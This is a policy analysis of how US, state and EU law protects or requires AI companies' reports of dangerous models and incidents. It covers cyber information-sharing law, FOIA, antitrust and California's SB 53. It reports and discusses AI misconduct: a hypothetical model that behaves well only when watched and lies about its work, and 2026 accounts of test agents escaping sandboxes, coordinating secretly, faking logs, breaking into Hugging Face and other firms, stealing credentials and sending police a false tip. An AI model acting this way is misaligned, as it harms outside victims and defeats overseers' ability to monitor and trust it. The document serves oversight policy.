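The strongest protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (separate from CISA, the agency with the same initials). The Act protects "cyber threat indicators", which under the U.S. Code (2024) include information necessary to describe or identify a security vulnerability or a way of exploiting one. Descriptions of the two flaws and the attacks on them clearly qualify.

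The test result is a harder case, because "six out of ten" describes the model and isn't needed to identify a particular flaw. A lawyer could argue that the figure describes a cybersecurity threat, which the Act also covers. But the U.S. Code (2020) defines such a threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm a system or its data. A model that nobody has released or misused has arguably not been part of any such action.

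Experts disagree about how much the definitions cover. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he could make "a good argument" that the definitions cover much of what AI needs, though he wanted Congress to update them. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argued that the Act does not cover current AI risks. A cautious lawyer will therefore assume that the test result is unprotected.

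Information that does qualify gets broad protection. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a private company for sharing an indicator in line with the Act. Agencies must withhold indicators from FOIA requests. Officials also can't use them to regulate a company's lawful activities, although the enacted text on the Cyber Policy Portal allows indicators to inform new cybersecurity rules.

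To keep its protection from lawsuits, a company also has to send indicators to the government through a process run by Homeland Security, with a few exceptions such as follow-up conversations. An engineer who only phoned a contact at the institute about the two flaws would probably not be protected. The automated version of this process passes indicators to seven departments and offices, and the U.S. Code lists Commerce among them. A developer therefore can't rely on the process to keep a flaw from Commerce, the department that restricted Anthropic.

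It is also uncertain whether the 2015 Act would protect everything companies give to Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse. In June, the law firm Ropes & Gray advised companies to confirm that whatever they gave it would be protected.

The Act also protects only the sharing itself. If the developer releases the model and criminals use it to cause a blackout, a power company can still sue over the release. If the model found the flaws by breaking into a real power company during a test, reporting them would not excuse the break-in.

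#### Is the Act still in force?

The Act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods in government funding bills. As of early December 2026, it is in force only until 11 December. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that banks, power companies and other industries wanted an extension to 2035.

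Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security committee, has blocked a long renewal of the Act because he wants it to include an amendment, largely unrelated to cybersecurity, that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. If the Act lapses again, information that companies have already shared will stay protected, but new reports will not be.

Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing during the year of short extensions. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share. That discouragement matters more for AI because most of the sharing arrangements are new.

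### Protected critical infrastructure information

An older law, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, suits the test result better. It covers non-public information about the security of systems such as the power grid, if a company voluntarily gives it to Homeland Security. According to the text on GovInfo, this includes security testing and any other "estimate of the vulnerability" of such systems. A finding that six of ten grid products have serious flaws appears to qualify, even though an AI model did the testing.

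The company must attach a statement that it is submitting the information voluntarily and expects protection. If CISA's staff accept the submission, it becomes protected critical infrastructure information, and agencies must refuse FOIA requests for it. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. An official who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year. The 2002 law has no expiry date, so this protection does not depend on the next funding bill.

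Protection depends on the recipient. The law covers a report submitted to Homeland Security, but not the same report sent only to the institute. It also does not protect the same facts in other records. A power company that sued the developer could not use the submission, but it could ask the court to order the developer to hand over its original test records.

### Trade secrets and FOIA requests

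Neither law does much to protect the company's description of how it trained its model, because the description contains no information about the grid. FOIA's fourth exemption, for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, fits better. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a company no longer has to prove that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm, only that it keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The exemption would probably cover the training methods, the testers' prompts and the release date until the company published them.

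The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. A company can't sue under the Act, but it can ask a court to stop an agency from unlawfully releasing the company's secrets. The Act does not prevent officials from passing a report to another agency when the law allows it, so it would not necessarily keep the institute from sharing the report with the NSA or the export-control office.

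FOIA's fourth exemption may not protect results that government scientists produce themselves, such as a score from the institute's own test, because it applies to information that an agency obtained from someone outside the government. NIST can deal with this through a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract that lets federal laboratories work with companies. Under such an agreement, NIST must keep the company's secrets confidential, and it can withhold the results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential business information had they come from the company.

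NIST has apparently not published the full text of the institute's agreements with developers, so outsiders can't tell whether the agreements include this five-year protection. The June executive order calls for confidentiality when developers lend models to the government, but only Congress, not the president, can create a new FOIA exemption for business secrets.

The table applies these rules to the power-grid report. The protection in the last column is the weakest because it limits only what officials may disclose and does not stop lawsuits.

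| Part of the report | 2015 cyber law | 2002 infrastructure law | Rules on business secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flaws, with working attacks | Protected, but needs the right route for protection from lawsuits | Probably protected | Uncertain, because the product belongs to another company |
| Flaws found in six of ten products | Doubtful | Probably protected | Probably protected until published |
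| Prompts and tools | Protected where they describe how to exploit a flaw | Doubtful | Probably protected |
| Training methods | Not protected | Not protected | Probably protected |
| Planned release date | Not protected | Not protected | Probably protected until announced |

A good lawyer would probably split the report. The flaws and the test result would go to Homeland Security with the statement that the 2002 law requires, and the rest would go to the institute under a confidentiality agreement or not be shared at all. A company with a large legal department and a week to spare could manage this, but the procedure is poorly suited to an urgent warning. It also keeps the test result from the people best able to judge it.

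The lawyer would still worry about the date on the report, because it is evidence of when the company knew about the danger. Ropes & Gray also warned that a court could later order disclosure of data about flaws shared with the clearinghouse. The 2015 Act creates no liability for a company that chooses not to share, so some lawyers will think it safest not to write a report.

### What the government has to protect

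Suppose the NSA already knows that a foreign army is studying the same grid software. Officials can discuss that intelligence only with people who have a security clearance and a need to know. The 2015 Act required agencies to develop ways to share classified indicators with cleared company representatives. A developer with no cleared staff might submit an excellent report and receive only a request for more details.

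Officials can also classify their own analysis of a company's finding. Classification keeps the analysis from FOIA requesters, but may also keep it from the engineers who could fix the model.

Dangerous information that is not classified has weaker protection. The Atomic Energy Act treats the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the start, whoever works it out. No equivalent law covers instructions for making a pathogen. FOIA has no general exemption for dangerous knowledge. In 2011, the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy could not use FOIA's exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold maps and data about explosives stored at one of its bases.

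If the institute's staff wrote down exactly how a model had helped them with a toxin, they would need another ground for refusing to release their notes. They could argue that the notes revealed a company's confidential information, or ask officials with classification authority to classify them. It would be safer to leave the most dangerous details with the developer than to collect them in an unclassified office.

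### A model that deceives its testers

Suppose instead that the developer finds during testing that its model behaves well when it seems to know people are watching and breaks rules when it seems to think they are not. The model also gives false accounts of what it has done.

The 2015 Act probably does not cover reports that a model lied about its work, because lying is not necessarily an attempt to harm the security of a computer system. It might cover reports that a model broke out of its test environment or tried to copy itself to an outside server, since either could be an unauthorised effort against a system. The Act is least likely to cover early signs of deception, which would be the most useful to report.

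The 2002 law is also a poor fit unless the behaviour threatens a power grid or other critical infrastructure. The rules on business secrets still apply because they do not depend on the type of danger. A cooperative research agreement also still applies if the company has one. The developer could therefore expect officials to keep the finding confidential, but would have no special protection if a regulator acted on the report or a plaintiff demanded it.

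This gives companies the least protection for reports on how unreleased models behave, which are the reports the government is least able to get elsewhere. Usually only the developer can see that behavior, whereas someone else may well discover a flaw in grid software.

### When rivals warn each other

Antitrust law mainly concerns agreements between competitors, so a developer that reports its own finding to the government faces little antitrust risk. The risk is greater when developers warn each other. Courts judge most exchanges of information by weighing their effects on competition, but they condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output almost automatically. They could see a pact to hold back new models as an agreement to limit output.

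The 2015 Act exempts the exchange of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law. The developer in the example could tell five rivals about its two flaws, and they could help each other deal with the threat. The Act would not protect them if they agreed to delay releasing their models by a month.

The Act might only partly cover distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on the model's answers. Its definition of a threat excludes actions that only break consumer terms of service, and some distillation through ordinary accounts might fit that description. Just Security quotes testimony by Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum that the Forum's members had not discussed how to counter distillation "given existing antitrust concerns".

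It is hard to know how much of this silence the law causes. Forum members already share jailbreaks under their 2025 agreement, and the Just Security article acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Its writers have a stake in the question because they developed an earlier legislative proposal and advised the sponsors of a bill. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to work together than the debate suggests. But an engineer who needs legal approval for each call to a rival will probably make fewer calls, even if most would be lawful.

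#### A bill for AI risks

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill modelled partly on the 2015 Act. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about six groups of AI risks without breaking antitrust law. These include help with biological or cyber weapons, theft by hostile countries, and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or switch off a model. The bill explicitly mentions deceptive activity, so it would cover the second example as well as the first.

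Companies could also agree to delay a model, but only if they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and the scope of the restriction. The department could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase overall risk.

The bill would give much less protection to reports to the government. It contains no general protection from lawsuits, and its FOIA exemption covers only the notices to the Justice Department. It would barely change the legal position of a developer that sent the institute evidence of deception. The House bill on the institute, H.R. 9363, would provide some of the missing protection by keeping such reports confidential.

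#### The dispute of autumn 2026

The antitrust question became much more public on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow development together and put more effort into safety. He thought the government could help by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day.

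Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued all four companies in a federal court in California, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They asked to represent other subscribers nationwide. They did not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

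Altman had taken a different view of the law from Amodei's. He welcomed federal safety requirements, but wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". The two positions are easier to reconcile than they sound, because existing law lets companies do a great deal of safety work together, including sharing test methods and jailbreaks. An agreement about how fast to build new models carries much more legal risk, and that was the subject of the lawsuit.

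Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of AI companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The request described in that report, a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, goes further than the narrow waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay.

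The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether companies needed special protection to slow or coordinate the release of new AI abilities. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One expert warned of a "long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan.

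Guidance is probably enough for ordinary warnings. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing about cyber threats, and they could do the same for AI. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and were working on new ones in July 2026. Adding an example to show that a developer may warn rivals about a jailbreak would take little work and give company lawyers something to cite.

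A promise by federal agencies not to sue would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs. That is the best argument for legislation. The 2015 Act became law only 20 months after the agencies' statement on cyber threats. Business review letters can also take months, which is too slow for a jailbreak that criminals are already using.

Guidance offers even less protection for a joint slowdown. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*, which rejected the argument that competition on price would endanger public safety. Agencies can't overrule that decision. For companies to delay dangerous models together, Congress would have to allow it or the government would have to order the delay, but a channel for warnings can be set up before either happens.

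### Could a company hide misconduct by reporting it?

Suppose an AI company's managers ignored their safety staff, released a model that could attack the power grid, and reported everything to CISA only after a blackout. If the law protected everything connected with a report, the company could use that report to keep the evidence from courts and regulators.

The existing laws avoid most of this problem by protecting the submission rather than the underlying facts. A court could still order the company to produce the managers' emails and the original test records from its files. The 2015 Act protects the company from being sued for sharing a flaw, but the company could still be sued for ignoring it.

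Schiff and Banks put further safeguards in their bill. A company accused of an antitrust violation would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any purpose other than safety was insubstantial. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. Exchanges of price information would stay illegal. These conditions would make abuse difficult, but they would also make the bill less reassuring to an honest company, which might have to go through much of a lawsuit before it could prove its defence. Under the 2015 Act, by contrast, courts must dismiss such cases promptly.

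A draft of the 2015 Act, posted on the Cyber Policy Portal, would not have required courts to dismiss cases against companies guilty of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Congress left that exception out of the final law. A law on AI reports could include it, though plaintiffs would then have a reason to allege gross negligence in almost every case.

Kolt and colleagues suggested combining protection from liability with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. This would address companies that report a harmless flaw but leave out a serious one. Supporters of the Schiff-Banks bill argue that legal protection makes misconduct harder to excuse. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said in a statement released by Senator Banks's office (2026) that companies that can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent".

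How regulators may use an honest report is a harder question. If they could never act on it, a developer could tell officials that its model was able to black out a city and then release the model on schedule. But few lawyers would approve a report that regulators could use for any purpose. Congress could bar agencies from fining a company over a problem it reported promptly, while letting them restrict the model until someone had dealt with the danger. The company would still risk losing sales during the restriction.

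## Can voluntary reporting be relied on?

Legal protection makes reporting less risky for developers, but they can usually still choose to tell the federal government nothing. Since President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110's reporting rule, no federal rule has specifically required AI companies to report dangerous models or accidents. In 2026, AI agents from four leading developers entered computer systems without permission. The companies' responses are the best evidence so far of what developers report when they don't have to.

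### Arguments for a choice and for a duty

People talk more freely to an agency that can't punish them, such as the institute. Five major developers already have testing agreements with it, so their staff know whom to call. An engineer can make that call within minutes, while a report required by law will usually wait for a lawyer. Companies can also volunteer information that legislators didn't think to require.

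Voluntary reporting works for software flaws. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's security staff discovered that AI agents had taken over Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages during tests. The company told Artifactory's maker, JFrog, about the flaw the next day, according to OpenAI's technical report on the case. The security industry has long agreed that the maker should hear first, and makers know what to do with such a report. OpenAI's staff had no equally obvious place to report that the agents were also leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet without permission.

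The argument for a legal duty to report is that voluntary disclosure can put a company at a disadvantage to rivals that stay silent. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). California's attorney general also announced an investigation. A rival that had the same accident and kept quiet would have avoided this scrutiny and might have looked safer. A legal duty spreads the burden across the industry, so customers can infer less from one company's report.

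### An illustration of the incentive

The figures in this illustration are invented. A company discovers that one of its agents has broken into a stranger's computers. Reporting this would cost the company $40 million in legal fees, lawsuits, lost customers and delays. If it hid the break-in and someone exposed it, the scandal would cost $200 million. The managers put the chance of exposure at 10%.

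Let *p* be the chance of exposure, *E* the cost of being exposed and *R* the cost of reporting. A company that cares only about money reports when *p* × *E* is greater than *R*. Here, silence has an expected cost of 10% × $200 million, or $20 million. That is half the cost of reporting, so the company does not report. The table shows the effect of several changes, with costs in millions of dollars.

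| Situation | Chance of exposure | Cost if exposed | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 10% | 200 | 20 | 40 | Stay silent |
| Fine of $1 million for hiding it | 10% | 201 | 20.1 | 40 | Stay silent |
| Fine of $300 million for hiding it | 10% | 500 | 50 | 40 | Report |
| Strong legal shield | 10% | 200 | 20 | 15 | Report |
| Better detection | 25% | 200 | 50 | 40 | Report |
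| $50 million fine, weak shield and slightly better detection | 15% | 250 | 37.5 | 35 | Report |

The $1 million fine is California's maximum for each violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. With a 10% chance of exposure, it adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of silence. A fine would have to exceed $200 million to change the company's decision. The European Union's maximum, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion.

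Better detection is powerful because it makes every loss from exposure more likely, including the customers a company would lose even without a fine. Governments can improve detection by protecting whistleblowers, sending in auditors or requiring companies to keep records. The last row of the table combines three modest measures, none of which would be enough alone.

A company's decision also depends on what its rivals do. Suppose reporting costs a company $40 million if it reports alone, but only $15 million if every other developer reports too, because journalists and customers no longer single anyone out. The expected cost of silence is still $20 million. The company will then report if the others do and stay silent if they don't, so either reporting or silence can persist across the industry. A legal duty to report could move the industry from silence to reporting, and so could one company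 that reports first.

Real managers also care about their reputation and doing the right thing, and they can only guess at the chance of exposure. The illustration is most useful for comparing policies. It gives little reason to expect a small fine alone to have much effect.

#### Could a duty favour companies that test less?

The company in the illustration knows about its break-in only because it looked, and a duty to report makes looking more expensive. Suppose thorough testing has a 30% chance of finding something reportable, and the report would again cost $40 million. For a company that always obeys the law, the duty adds $12 million to the expected cost of testing. A careless competitor that skips this testing avoids that cost and can truthfully say it has nothing to report. Raising the fine for concealment doesn't help, because the competitor isn't concealing anything.

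Kolt and colleagues had this worry about a duty to disclose test results. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by requiring companies to run tests and keep records as well as report, or by fining a company for an accident it should have noticed. But then someone has to judge whether the company looked hard enough, which is much closer to ordinary regulation than a reporting duty is.

### The incidents of 2026

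In July OpenAI turned off some safeguards and used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to have no direct access to the internet, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. They guessed that the answers to the test might be on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, and broke into its servers between 11 and 13 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and that 700 joined the attack.

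OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and found agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. The agents took over Artifactory on 26 June, but OpenAI discovered this only on 5 July. It then rebuilt the program and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for incidents had not understood what the agents' messages meant.

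Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days before OpenAI's announcement, described an attack run from start to finish by AI agents. The company had also gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and told Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cited a Wall Street Journal report that this was roughly ten days after the intrusion.

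OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Within two days of starting, its staff had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials it stole there to get further into the company's systems.

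The first search had missed some records. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, while collecting transcripts for outside reviewers. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Other cases came out over the following weeks:

- On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
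- Meta confirmed a break-in by one of its models, which CNN covered in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026).
- Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, according to the Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).
- Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

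The table sets out the timing and the route of each warning.

| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed | Who heard about it, and how | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face that week; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | Whether and when OpenAI told a federal agency |
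| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | Unknown | The public, through a Reuters report | Whether OpenAI told the site's owner or any government |
| Claude models enter three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic began telling the victims on 27 July and told the public on 30 July | Whether and when Anthropic told a federal agency |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters another outside system | January | August | Anthropic told those affected, then the public on 9 September | Whether and when Anthropic told a federal agency |
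| Claude Mythos 5 in British government tests | Unknown | Unknown | The British institute published a report on 4 August | When American officials heard |
| Meta model enters another company | Unknown | Unknown | Meta confirmed it publicly by August | When the victim and officials heard |
| Gemini enters three companies | Unknown | Unknown | Google confirmed it publicly by September | When the victims and officials heard |
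| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | July | About two months later | Anthropic told the police, then the public in October | Whether any federal agency heard before the public |

#### How well did voluntary reporting work?

Most of the delay came before anyone at the company understood what had happened. Once Anthropic found its first three cases, it took three days to start telling the victims and six to tell the public, but the earliest of those cases had gone unnoticed for about three months. The January case went unnoticed for about seven months. OpenAI went public one day after connecting its agents to Hugging Face. A stricter reporting deadline would therefore have changed little, while a rule requiring companies to check their test records promptly would probably have helped much more.

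Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence than OpenAI's that companies will report honestly when they aren't required to. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach at first had noticed anything, so it could probably have kept the break-ins secret. OpenAI had less choice, because Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. In the illustration's terms, OpenAI's chance of exposure was close to 100%.

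But Anthropic started its search only after OpenAI's announcement, and by then a second admission was bound to attract less blame than the first. In its disclosure, Anthropic also listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's. Meta and Google made their admissions later still. The sequence fits the idea that one company's report makes it easier for the next company to report, though the companies may simply have looked harder once they knew what to look for.

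Under a voluntary system, the company decides which accidents are serious enough to mention, and the hijacking of the German website shows the risk of relying on that. On 28 July, OpenAI updated its announcement to say that it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI (2026)). That may well be true, since hijacking one website is less serious. But the website's owner might have ranked it differently, and the public heard about the hijacking from journalists.

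A company can also choose which questions outsiders may ask. OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study its agents' behaviour. Mission Local reported that the company limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the problem. Their report was still valuable, and no law required OpenAI to allow it. But it could not explain why nobody stopped the test in June, which an official would probably ask first.

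The federal government's part is the hardest to establish. In its announcement and updates, OpenAI described contacting Hugging Face, as well as the maker of the flawed software and the owners of other affected services. Anthropic's July account describes notices to its testing partner, the victims and the team that runs the software registry. Both companies have testing agreements with the institute and may have called their contacts there, as Anthropic had briefed officials about Mythos in the spring, but neither mentioned notifying a government agency in those announcements. That is a poor result for a channel meant to warn the government, because officials could have told other developers to check their own tests in the days before Anthropic thought of doing so.

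### What state and European law require

Some developers are already legally required to report incidents, but not to the US federal government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have also enacted incident-reporting laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the table gives its terms as Governor Kathy Hochul announced them when she signed it in December 2025. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required serious-incident reports from companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category that includes the most powerful models.

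| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or dangerous deception of the developer | Safety incidents, in a law similar to California's | Death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |
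| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives it | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | The state | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

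#### Why California heard nothing about the hack

SB 53 looks well suited to a case like OpenAI's. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a developer must report the date of a critical safety incident, a short description of it, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved a model the company was using internally. The public can also file reports. The state exempts these reports from public-records requests and can pass them to the federal government.

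At a hearing on 10 August, however, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured. The law also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the harm to Hugging Face was far below that.

The clause on deception is more debatable. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it exempts tests designed to bring out that deception. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI was testing their ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive, so the exemption does not clearly apply. The state could have argued that agents able to break out, coordinate and hide what they had done do increase catastrophic risk. Its officials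 chose the narrower reading, and a company's lawyers would probably do the same.

Late amendments weakened the law. They limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Restoring the original penalty would not do much, since in the illustration it would have raised the expected cost of not reporting from $20 million to $21 million. The limit to actual harm matters more, because reports of near misses are the most useful for preventing the next accident, and the amended law does not cover many near misses.

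State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits. The audits might have found the agents' message board before July, but nobody can know whether auditors would have looked there.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed as a bill, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). This fits the argument about rivals, because a company that has already been harmed by disclosing gains if its competitors have to disclose as well. OpenAI may also have learned from the accident.

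#### Checking whether companies comply

The California law partly addresses the worry about companies that test less, because it requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, including any tests they promised. In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI had broken this law. The group told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its newest models.

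An outside group could make that complaint because a missing publication, unlike a missing incident report, is easy to spot. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

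Large developers also have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. No federal rule gives officials comparable information about models that companies use only internally. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warned that these filings could become a formality, since companies must send them even when nothing has changed. Whether that happens will depend on whether agency staff read the filings closely enough to ask follow-up questions.

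California has not published how many incident reports it has received. The agency must produce an anonymised summary every year, beginning in January 2027. The total may be very small, since a break-in by hundreds of agents did not meet the law's reporting threshold. If so, legislators will learn more from the summary about that threshold than about the safety of AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to carry out the law, likewise concluded that California still had to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

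#### Europe's inquiries

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to the Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

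The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) reported that some lawyers think the AI Act may not cover these cases because it exempts research. That argument is easier to make for the internal model that did most of the hacking at OpenAI than for GPT-5.6, which also took part and was already available for customers to buy. If the exemption applies, Europe has the same gap as California. Companies would have to report on the products they sell but not on the tests in which their most capable models run with the fewest safeguards.

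The investigations may also discourage companies from volunteering information. Anthropic published a detailed account of break-ins that the first victims had not noticed, and now faces a possible fine. The Commission could limit this effect by reducing penalties for companies that disclose promptly. If it doesn't, the next company that finds such a case in its records will have a financial reason not to report it.

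### What Washington has chosen so far

The Trump administration has relied on promises. In September, after the reports of agents escaping their tests, Trump asked the leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By 8 November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The pact therefore changes little in the illustration. It creates no known fine or legal shield. A company caught breaking a public promise to the president could be embarrassed, but without monitoring the pact does not make exposure more likely.

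The August testing framework might also ask for incident reports, but the White House had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September, and apparently still had not by early December.

Members of Congress have proposed firmer rules. In August the Center for American Progress, a think tank, described two recently introduced bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address the risks of frontier models and the government's power to restrict them. It wanted Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, provided that the government disclosed the restriction, courts could review it and perhaps Congress could overturn it. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill that includes a flaw-reporting programme, but the programme would be voluntary.

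Officials can't use a power to switch off a model unless they hear about the danger in time, so that power depends on accident reporting. But if every report could lead to a shutdown, companies would have a strong reason to define "accident" as narrowly as possible. Congress could separate the two by requiring companies to report any unauthorised entry into an outsider's systems, whatever the damage, and reserving restrictions for companies that fail to fix the cause. This reporting rule would have covered the break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's victims without requiring anyone to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

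#### Overriding the states

While Congress debates a federal reporting requirement, the administration and some legislators have tried to remove the state ones. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would override these laws for three years, was apparently still a draft in early December, and California was still implementing SB 53.

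Companies have a fair complaint about the current reporting rules. After January, a developer that has one serious accident may have to report it to California within 15 days, to New York within 72 hours and to the European Union without undue delay, all under different definitions. No federal agency is entitled to a copy. A single federal report would be simpler, but if Congress removes the state laws before it creates a federal duty to report, no American law will specifically require developers to report these accidents.

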